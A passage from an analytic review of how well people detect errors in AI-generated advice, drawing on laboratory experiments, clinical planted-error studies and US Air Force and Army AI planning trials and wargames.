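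The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not whether they were right to do so. Experts who change their answers less often might be better at spotting bad advice, or they might just be stubborn. Most participants were also poor at telling two aircraft apart. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to a source described as well tested.

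Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only rounds where the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background, the researchers estimated switching rates of 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

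The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the source was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for military staffs, but it doesn't prove that military or AI training made the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public.

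These low rates are hard to compare directly with Shaw and Nave's because the tasks were so different. But it probably matters whether people form their own answer before they see the AI's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants already had an answer to defend, while Shaw and Nave's could open the chatbot before they had thought about the question. A planner who starts from a model's draft is more like Shaw and Nave's participants, so the reassuring results from West Point may apply better to staffs who sketch their own plan first.

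### Rejecting correct advice

Several of these experiments found that people often failed to accept good work. Detection rates don't capture this error, because even a useless reviewer who rejected every draft would have a rate of 100%.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%. Both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

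These figures are probably much too high. The researchers counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it, but they seem to have included rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer. The comparison covers 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people, five rounds each, four-ninths of them with an AI, or about 1,560). If so, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds, so this could have happened often.

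The other experiments give clearer evidence of under-reliance. Chen and colleagues' participants rejected about one in eight of the classical solver's plans, although all of the solver's plans were correct. Palod and colleagues' participants rejected 40% of right answers when they had no explanation, and about 25% when they had a reasoning trace. Explanations can therefore reduce under-reliance even when they do not help people catch errors. Rejecting right answers was not necessarily unreasonable in Palod and colleagues' experiment, because participants could seldom check an answer and the AI was wrong half the time.

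People can also miss good advice by not asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants did not open the chatbot on 46% of the questions where it would have given them the right answer. Partly for this reason, they got 29% of those questions wrong.

Planners who reject a good draft usually lose time, but they can also end up with a worse plan. When He and colleagues let people edit a correct plan for setting alarms, the share of correct results fell from 95 to 75% among those who did not supervise the plan's execution. In combat, the harm can be far greater. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Training that only warns people against trusting AI could make such errors more likely.

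### Whether people and AI do better together

Both kinds of error limit what a person and an AI can achieve together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a medium-sized gain, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

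Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. From 420 papers, they estimated that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches the earlier one even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

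The shortfall could come from people following bad advice, rejecting good advice or both, and the average doesn't show which. The comparison is also demanding because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, while a staff often won't know in advance whether the model or the planner would do better on a particular task. Since a person has to remain responsible for a military plan, the gain over people working alone is more relevant. But that figure combines measures such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, so it doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

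Results varied greatly between experiments. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, so studies that rely on them may understate what trained staff could gain. People also gained more when the AI supplied an explanation, which is consistent with Palod and colleagues' experiment, where participants accepted right answers more often when they were given explanations.

Combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this may reflect other features of those experiments, so researchers would need to test the effect of dividing the work directly. In the Velm case, the planner might decide who leaves first and what to do if the bridge closes, and the model might then calculate the driving times and fuel. The planner would still have to check the calculations, but would have thought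 about the hospital and the bridge before seeing a draft that left them out.

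## Medical experiments in which clinicians checked faulty AI output

Few participants in the laboratory studies had professional knowledge of what they were judging. Clinicians have such knowledge, and many already review text drafted by language models, such as replies to patients, consultation notes, and discharge summaries (accounts of a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor). Some medical researchers have deliberately given clinicians faulty AI output and counted how many errors they caught.

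### Why researchers plant errors

In a planted-error experiment, researchers put mistakes into some of the AI's output, mix it with correct output and ask professionals to work through all of it. They then calculate the detection rate from the number of mistakes that remain.

A pilot in a working hospital can't measure detection this way. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. They evaluated 356 of the 7,545 notes. According to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of such tools, the physicians reported omissions in 18% of the evaluated notes, hallucinations in 11.5% and an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm in 5.3%. These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed. If they overlooked as many omissions as they found, the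 true share of notes with omissions could be twice as high.

Time savings and satisfaction are even weaker evidence of careful checking. At Stanford, 11 hospital physicians used AI-drafted summaries for ten weeks. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports low potential for harm, less burnout and modest time savings, and epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that the physicians used AI text in 57% of their final notes. Physicians who miss an error spend no time fixing it and have no reason to be dissatisfied with it, so careless reviewers could report the same time savings and satisfaction as careful ones.

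The amount of editing is also a poor guide to a draft's accuracy. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited less of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones (31.5% compared with 44.8%). But the senior physicians who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

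### Faulty replies to patients

The medical experiment most like checking a drafted order is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors.

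Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four faulty replies. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third did not treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, so they caught about one in three. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child. In the earlier calculation, a similar detection rate left an error in about a quarter of drafts.

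Between 35 and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the reply but left the error in. Corrections to an order's wording are therefore weak evidence that a planner has checked its substance.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance, 95% found the drafts helpful, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and 75% considered them safe to use. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that these sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. This fits the research on complacency, but the experiment could not test it because the number of faulty drafts did not vary. The experiment also had no comparison group that wrote replies without drafts, so it is unclear how many physicians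 would have missed the ketoacidosis without the misleading draft.

The reply about the child gave generic advice about stomach viruses but left out the warning that mattered, much as the Velm order left out a branch for the bridge. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found relatively more errors of this kind in drafts that clinicians had used, including failures to direct a patient to more urgent care. The researchers had expected clinicians to discard drafts with obvious faults but miss subtler errors in reasoning. Omissions may also be common in AI output before clinicians check it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians who commented on inaccurate AI summaries mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations.

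### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for one group, while the other group's had no errors. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

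Three physicians scored participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with some wrong advice.

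These averages appear to cover all six cases, so they probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis only about 62% of the time in the other three.

The scores do not measure how often physicians detected wrong advice. The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so some of the fall in scores may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so although the 20-hour course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, it may still have helped.

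A second trial from 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that warnings can help physicians judge AI advice. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three different LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

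Experience also offers some protection against faulty AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A planner who has just read a series of sound drafts is in a similar position, although the radiologists judged images rather than text.

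Less experienced people may also gain more from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. A staff that has its most junior planner check the model's draft might therefore save the most work but also miss the most errors.

Some clinicians also accept advice they have doubts about. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, an AI recommendation for each of 21 fictitious patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than the correct ones on a seven-point trust scale, but still accepted half of the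 wrong ones (374 of 748).

The true detection rate may be slightly lower, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Even if all 50 were for wrong recommendations, participants actively rejected at least 43% of the wrong recommendations. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently verified their professional credentials.

Choudhury and colleagues' participants also rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an AI adviser at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya and found that clinicians there also ignored many recommendations that would have helped. They said they lost confidence in the tool after it gave responses that did not fit the case. Wrong advice that a reviewer catches can therefore still do harm, by making the reviewer less willing to accept correct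 advice later.

### When AI help improved the result

A reviewer can miss many errors and still do better with AI than without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. The physicians' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

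The study used errors the assistant made on its own, not errors planted by the researchers. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it in an estimated 55.8% of assisted consultations. In the unassisted consultations, the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden, and the physicians still matched its wrong diagnosis in 38.8%. Much of what looks like following bad advice may therefore be people making the same mistake independently. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. One author worked for the assistant's manufacturer. The physicians without the assistant could not consult other references.

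How the AI presents its advice may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its answer with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step version clearly improved accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI.

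When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like those who saw little explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of diagnoses gave its wrong first choice 63 to 80% of the time. The list included a short justification for each diagnosis but apparently no direct argument against the first, which may be why it did not help as the opposing arguments seemed to in Palod and colleagues' experiment. A staff that asks a model to rank several courses of action could have the same problem.

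There were few wrong diagnoses to compare, though. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the ranked list, five with the brief answer and four with the reasoning, so the errors in some versions may have been more tempting than those in others. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where it was right in every version or wrong in every version, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

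Doctors' review of AI drafts seems to have worked well in a trial in Kyoto. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors either to write documents about six simulated patients from scratch or to edit AI drafts. Seventeen doctors completed the trial. Specialists who were not told how each document had been written scored its overall quality out of ten.

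| Document | Unedited AI draft | Written by a physician | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The physicians' editing raised the scores of the AI's drafts by about two points. The edited referral letters scored higher than letters written from scratch by a statistically significant margin, but in the main analysis the edited summaries did not. Using AI did not significantly change the time either document took. The task was well suited to review because the model mainly copied facts from the patient's record into a fixed template, and the physician had the same record. However, a single specialist scored each document and often guessed correctly how it had been written. The scores also measure overall quality, not the share of errors the physicians removed.

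Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in *Editing with AI*, in which nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. Other surgeons in the study rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of the 144 that began as editable AI drafts. The AI-assisted answers may have been rated better partly because they were longer, averaging 335 characters compared with 90.

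The surgeons edited only 34 of those 144 drafts. They caught serious errors, such as a claim that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. But one surgeon, who would have told a patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". A commander's staff might let a doubtful planning assumption through for the same reason.

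People whose whole task was to find errors had the highest detection rates. *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which researchers inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. The errors included omissions, misspellings and confusions between left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors on average, and less senior radiologists found 80.0%.

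Checking can also work well when the reviewer has something definite to compare the text with. *For the record*, a review of clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A transcript can be checked against what the speaker said, but much of a plan has no right answer to check against.

### Detection rates compared

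The studies used different criteria for whether a clinician had caught an error. Biro and colleagues required physicians to correct the text, while Spitzer and colleagues only required radiologists to give a different diagnosis from the AI's, even if the new diagnosis was also wrong. The table leaves out Qazi and colleagues' trials because they measured the quality of the reasoning rather than the number of errors caught.

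| Study | Reviewers | Errors | What counts as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | In 4 of 18 drafted replies | Correcting the reply | 33% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 clinicians, mostly nurses | 11 of 21 recommendations, planted | Rejecting the recommendation | 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 suggestions, planted | Rating the mammogram correctly | 20–46%, rising with experience |
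| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians | The AI's own | Giving a different first diagnosis | 44% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, brief answer | Radiologists | The AI's own, in 5 of 20 cases | Giving a different diagnosis | 69–75% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list | Radiologists | The AI's own, in 7 of 20 cases | Giving a different diagnosis | 20–37% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | Radiologists | The AI's own, in 4 of 20 cases | Giving a different diagnosis | 70% |
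| RSNA | 6 radiologists | 150 in 200 reports, planted | Finding the error | 80–89% |

Most reviewers who had to write a reply or make a diagnosis caught at most half of the errors, while those who only had to look for errors caught at least 80%. This suggests that proofreading should be a separate task, but no study in the table randomly assigned people to the two tasks. The kinds of error also differed, and a misspelling is easier to see than a missed diagnosis.

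In every experiment with a known error rate, at least a fifth of the outputs were wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so planners checking a more reliable model could have lower detection rates than those in the table.

### How checking a plan differs

A clinician usually has better evidence than a planner to check a draft against. The child's message in Biro and colleagues' simulation described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, and in a real clinic a test could have confirmed the diagnosis. A planner has no such test for the claim that an enemy will defend the northern bank. Reports about the enemy may be incomplete or out of date, and some may be meant to deceive.

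Facts about a planner's own side can be easier to check than facts about a patient. A staff can call the fuel depot or send someone to count the trucks, while a physician often depends on what a patient remembers. The driving time and the fuel shortage in the Velm order should therefore be easier to check than many diagnoses, if the reviewer thinks to check them.

An opponent makes the rest of the plan harder to check because they might study it and look for a way to defeat it. A course of action that was sound when the reviewer approved it could be a mistake by the evening. Diseases can change unexpectedly, but they don't deliberately work against a doctor's plan. Civilian emergency planners are closer to clinicians in this respect, because a flood doesn't deliberately work against a plan either.

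Clinicians also have more chances than military planners to learn from their mistakes, since they often find out whether a patient recovered. Many military plans are never carried out. Those that are carried out can fail for reasons unrelated to the draft, or succeed because soldiers quietly worked around an error.

This difference may matter less than it seems, because feedback evidently doesn't guarantee good scrutiny. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, yet participants still accepted half of the wrong ones. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the results of each treatment but struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. Without feedback, though, a planning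 staff has little idea how many errors it misses.

A plan is also longer than most of the texts in these experiments. The unedited drafts in Sharma and colleagues' study were a few sentences each. An operation order can have many annexes, and changing the route in one can make the fuel figure in another wrong. A reviewer who checks each page separately could miss the contradiction.

A staff often has more time and more people than the clinicians in these experiments had. Sharma and colleagues' surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on each editable draft, and some of Choudhury and colleagues' participants had only 45 seconds per case. A staff may have days to prepare a plan, with a logistician to check the fuel and an engineer to check the bridge. Because these specialists know different things, they should be less likely to miss the same errors than two reviewers with the same training.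 The staff can also wargame the plan before anyone carries it out. A staff loses much of this advantage in a fast-moving operation.

The medical rates are therefore a better guide to how often planners would notice wrong or missing details in a plan than to how often they would notice misjudgements. Researchers could plant a wrong fuel figure in an order or remove an alternative route, then count how many planners notice, much as Biro and colleagues did with replies to patients. They would find it harder to plant a misjudgement of the enemy, because experienced officers might disagree about whether it was an error.

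## Military trials, wargames and staff exercises

Since 2025, American officers have tried out AI planning tools in trials, wargames and training exercises. Unlike most participants in the laboratory studies, these officers plan as part of their job. But the organisers mostly wanted to know how quickly a tool plans and how good its plans are, which they could learn without counting the faulty plans that people let through. Most of the evidence from these events about how well people detect faults comes from incidents that someone happened to notice.

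### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Software teams, mostly from companies, watch battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and then build tools to help them. The battle managers solve simulated problems with and without the tools, and the Air Force compares the results. It has not named the companies, and their tools were not necessarily LLMs.

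In the first trial, in April 2025, the tools helped decide what action to take against a target. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force said the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. The second trial, DASH-2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for each target. Robert Claude, a Space Force general on the team behind the trials, told reporters that the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

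The general also said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that their errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. Like the fuel shortage in the Velm order, this error makes a plan infeasible although every sentence in it may be true. To catch it, a reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the forecast is, and think to consider them together.

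The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), sounds more positive and puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". This doesn't contradict the general, because the release gives no error rate for the staff, whose own plans may have contained just as many errors. According to the release, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case.

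*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (DefenseScoop, 2025), by a reporter who watched part of the trial, describes how people used the tools. When a task arrived, the software displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with its reasons, and the reasons gave battle managers more confidence in their decisions. Seeing reasoning did not help participants in Palod and colleagues' study catch wrong answers, so this extra confidence isn't evidence of better checking.

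The scenario also included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, which Air Force battle managers seldom work with. One sergeant said the tools were valuable because they suggested options nobody would otherwise have thought of, but admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Battle managers are least able to check unfamiliar options, even though these may be the most useful.

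### How long it takes to check ten options

If a battle manager needs five minutes to check each course of action, checking the AI's ten options would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write three of their own. Checking only three would take 15 minutes, so using the AI would save almost no time.

The checking time of five minutes per option is an assumption, and it is probably too long for a simple strike, because the staff took only about 5.3 minutes to write each option. In the GDPval figures that Lijo used, experts took 27% as long to review a draft as to do the task themselves. At that rate, a battle manager would check each option in about 1.4 minutes and all ten in about 14. The tool would still save hardly any time, but it would give the commander ten checked options instead of three.

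Tools from two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

| Time to check one option | Ten options | 300 options |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 1.4 minutes | 14 minutes | 7 hours |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 hours |

Nobody will read 300 options during an air battle, so people have to rely on the software's ranking. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The computer recommends and ranks the options, and a person makes the final decisions. If the best option is ranked 200th, the reviewer will probably never see it. A ranking may also make it harder to reject a bad option at the top, as it seemed to for the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

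More options are useful only if reviewers can tell which ones are bad. Suppose seven of ten options are sound, and the reviewer accepts all seven but catches only one of the three faulty ones, a detection rate similar to the physicians' in Biro and colleagues' simulation. The reviewer then passes nine options to the commander, two of which (22%) are faulty.

### Whether weaker planners can judge stronger plans

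At DASH-3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce complete courses of action. The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that evaluators considered 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the staff's. The tools took less than a minute and the staff about 19 minutes.

The comparison put the staff at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to learn about 20 pages of background, with unclassified substitutes for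 their usual data, and they often forgot or misremembered it.

The tools had the same background material, but the company behind the best one had put all the data into a consistent format and rewritten the narrative parts for its software. Human preparation therefore contributed to the 97%. The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the staff's overall result. That comparison favours the AI even if the average tool was no better than the staff.

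The 97% might also exclude some of the errors the general described after DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. A tool that ignored clouds might therefore have lost fewer points than it would have in a real operation.

Someone who writes viable plans only 48% of the time can still be a useful reviewer, because recognising a sound plan is often easier than writing one. A participant who had forgotten a missile's range could look it up when they saw the missile in a finished plan, but the airman who knew nothing about electronic warfare wouldn't know what to look up. Whether poor planners make poor reviewers therefore depends on why they plan poorly, and in DASH-3 the reasons included forgetting, inexperience and haste.

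A poor reviewer could even make the results worse. A tool that is right 97% of the time would produce about three faulty plans in 100. Suppose the reviewer catches one of them and also rejects 12% of the sound plans, the rate at which Chen and colleagues' participants rejected the classical solver's correct plans. That makes about 13 rejections, 12 of them mistaken. If the staff replace all 13 with their own plans, and 48% of those are viable, about seven of the replacements will be faulty. With the two the reviewer missed, the final set would contain about nine faulty plans, compared with three if nobody had checked.

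If the staff replaced each rejected option with another from the tool, only two or three of the 100 would be faulty. With a very reliable tool, what the staff do after rejecting a plan can therefore matter more than how many faults they catch. The example combines rates from unrelated experiments and treats all faults as equally serious, although catching one plan that would have led to an attack on friendly troops could justify a dozen mistaken rejections.

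Reviewers may also relax as a tool gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Trust rose during DASH-3. An initially sceptical lieutenant told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased the lieutenant's trust. That response was reasonable, but it doesn't show whether participants could find the 20% that needed fixing.

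### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a trial called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the weapons, and a third added support such as refuelling and surveillance. In each simulation, the tools came from different companies.

Errors can build up in such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 91% of the time. Ohlund has said generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, each with 97% reliability, about a third of the plans would contain an error. A reviewer who sees only the final plan might have trouble noticing that the first tool misread the target, because every later step would be consistent with that mistake.

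Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that participants in MASH served as "expert evaluators" who tested the tools' logic and reported problems to developers sitting behind them. Because their job was to look for weaknesses, they might have been more alert than people who use a finished product. One captain said that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That leaves roughly ten minutes per tasking to read, check and choose the options. The captain did not say how many errors the team found.

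Two months later, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way and that early trends pointed to faster decisions and more viable options, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The Air Force ran another DASH round in July. In its scenario, the rules of engagement could change during the battle, so an option that was acceptable when the tool generated it might not be by the time someone approved it. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes how software measured the process in real time and how the tools could free up operators' attention, but doesn't report what share of the options was viable.

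None of the published results from these five rounds includes a detection rate, but the Air Force may already have the data to calculate one. Its researchers recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH-2, and its evaluators judged which options were viable in DASH-3. If they also recorded the battle managers' decisions, they could count how many of the faulty options the managers approved.

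### The Army War College's games

Instructors at the US Army War College watched more closely how staffs treated an AI's output. In May 2025 they tested Scale AI's Donovan in a week-long classified wargame. The college's *Issue Papers* describes it as the first such game about the war plans of a theatre army, the headquarters for Army forces in a region.

Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan lacked several abilities that planning requires. When staff asked it how long a movement would take, it guessed from its database instead of calculating. It reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable, and it lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory. The instructors identified these faults, but the company did not correct them, partly because the contract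 paid for licences, not further development.

A planner who knows that a tool's arithmetic is unreliable can redo every calculation. Flaws are harder to catch in a plan that looks complete. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe another War College game, set in the Pacific and held on 18 July 2025. The organisers had discouraged a team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, recommended a plan that seemed valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it.

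About 30 minutes into the game, the players realised that they didn't have the resources to carry out the plan. One of them still deferred to Donovan and said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game as a result.

The team missed the error when they read the plan and found it only when they played the plan out. This supports the usual practice of wargaming a plan before anyone carries it out. The remark is a clear case of automation bias, but it was a single remark by one player, and a plan written by a human colleague might have anchored the team too. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

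They also describe a crisis exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists wrote proposals for responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator, who had run the exercise before, noticed the omission. The students and the model had both worked from a scenario that did not mention Taiwan, so they overlooked the same thing.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make inferences about situations without precedent. Taiwan is a poor example of this, because a model's training data would contain a great deal about China and Taiwan. A broader question might have been enough to make the model mention Taiwan. The students also did not follow all of Donovan's advice. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

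### Planners working outside their own field

The Marine Corps' Command and Staff College let a small number of students use an LLM in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) found from student surveys and the vendor's usage data that students used the tool most in the early steps, especially mission analysis, and were more likely to use it outside their own expertise. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner.

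The students used the model most in unfamiliar fields, where they were least able to check it. They had a sensible reason, since they expected it to know the basics of another field better than the advanced points of their own, and experts who did consult it often found that it told them nothing new. But an artillery officer who could spot a wrong firing range from memory might not recognise a wrong rate of fuel consumption. Unnoticed errors in mission analysis are also risky because the staff builds the rest of the plan on that analysis.

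The survey measured use and satisfaction, so the model may have made few errors at this basic level. Students also tended to ask each other rather than the model, which would give an inexperienced logistics planner a chance to ask someone who knew. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and felt little need for the tool. Real staffs may not always have that choice. An Army division's operations officer told Barry and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, that staffs short of people or experience often find it easier "to edit than create".

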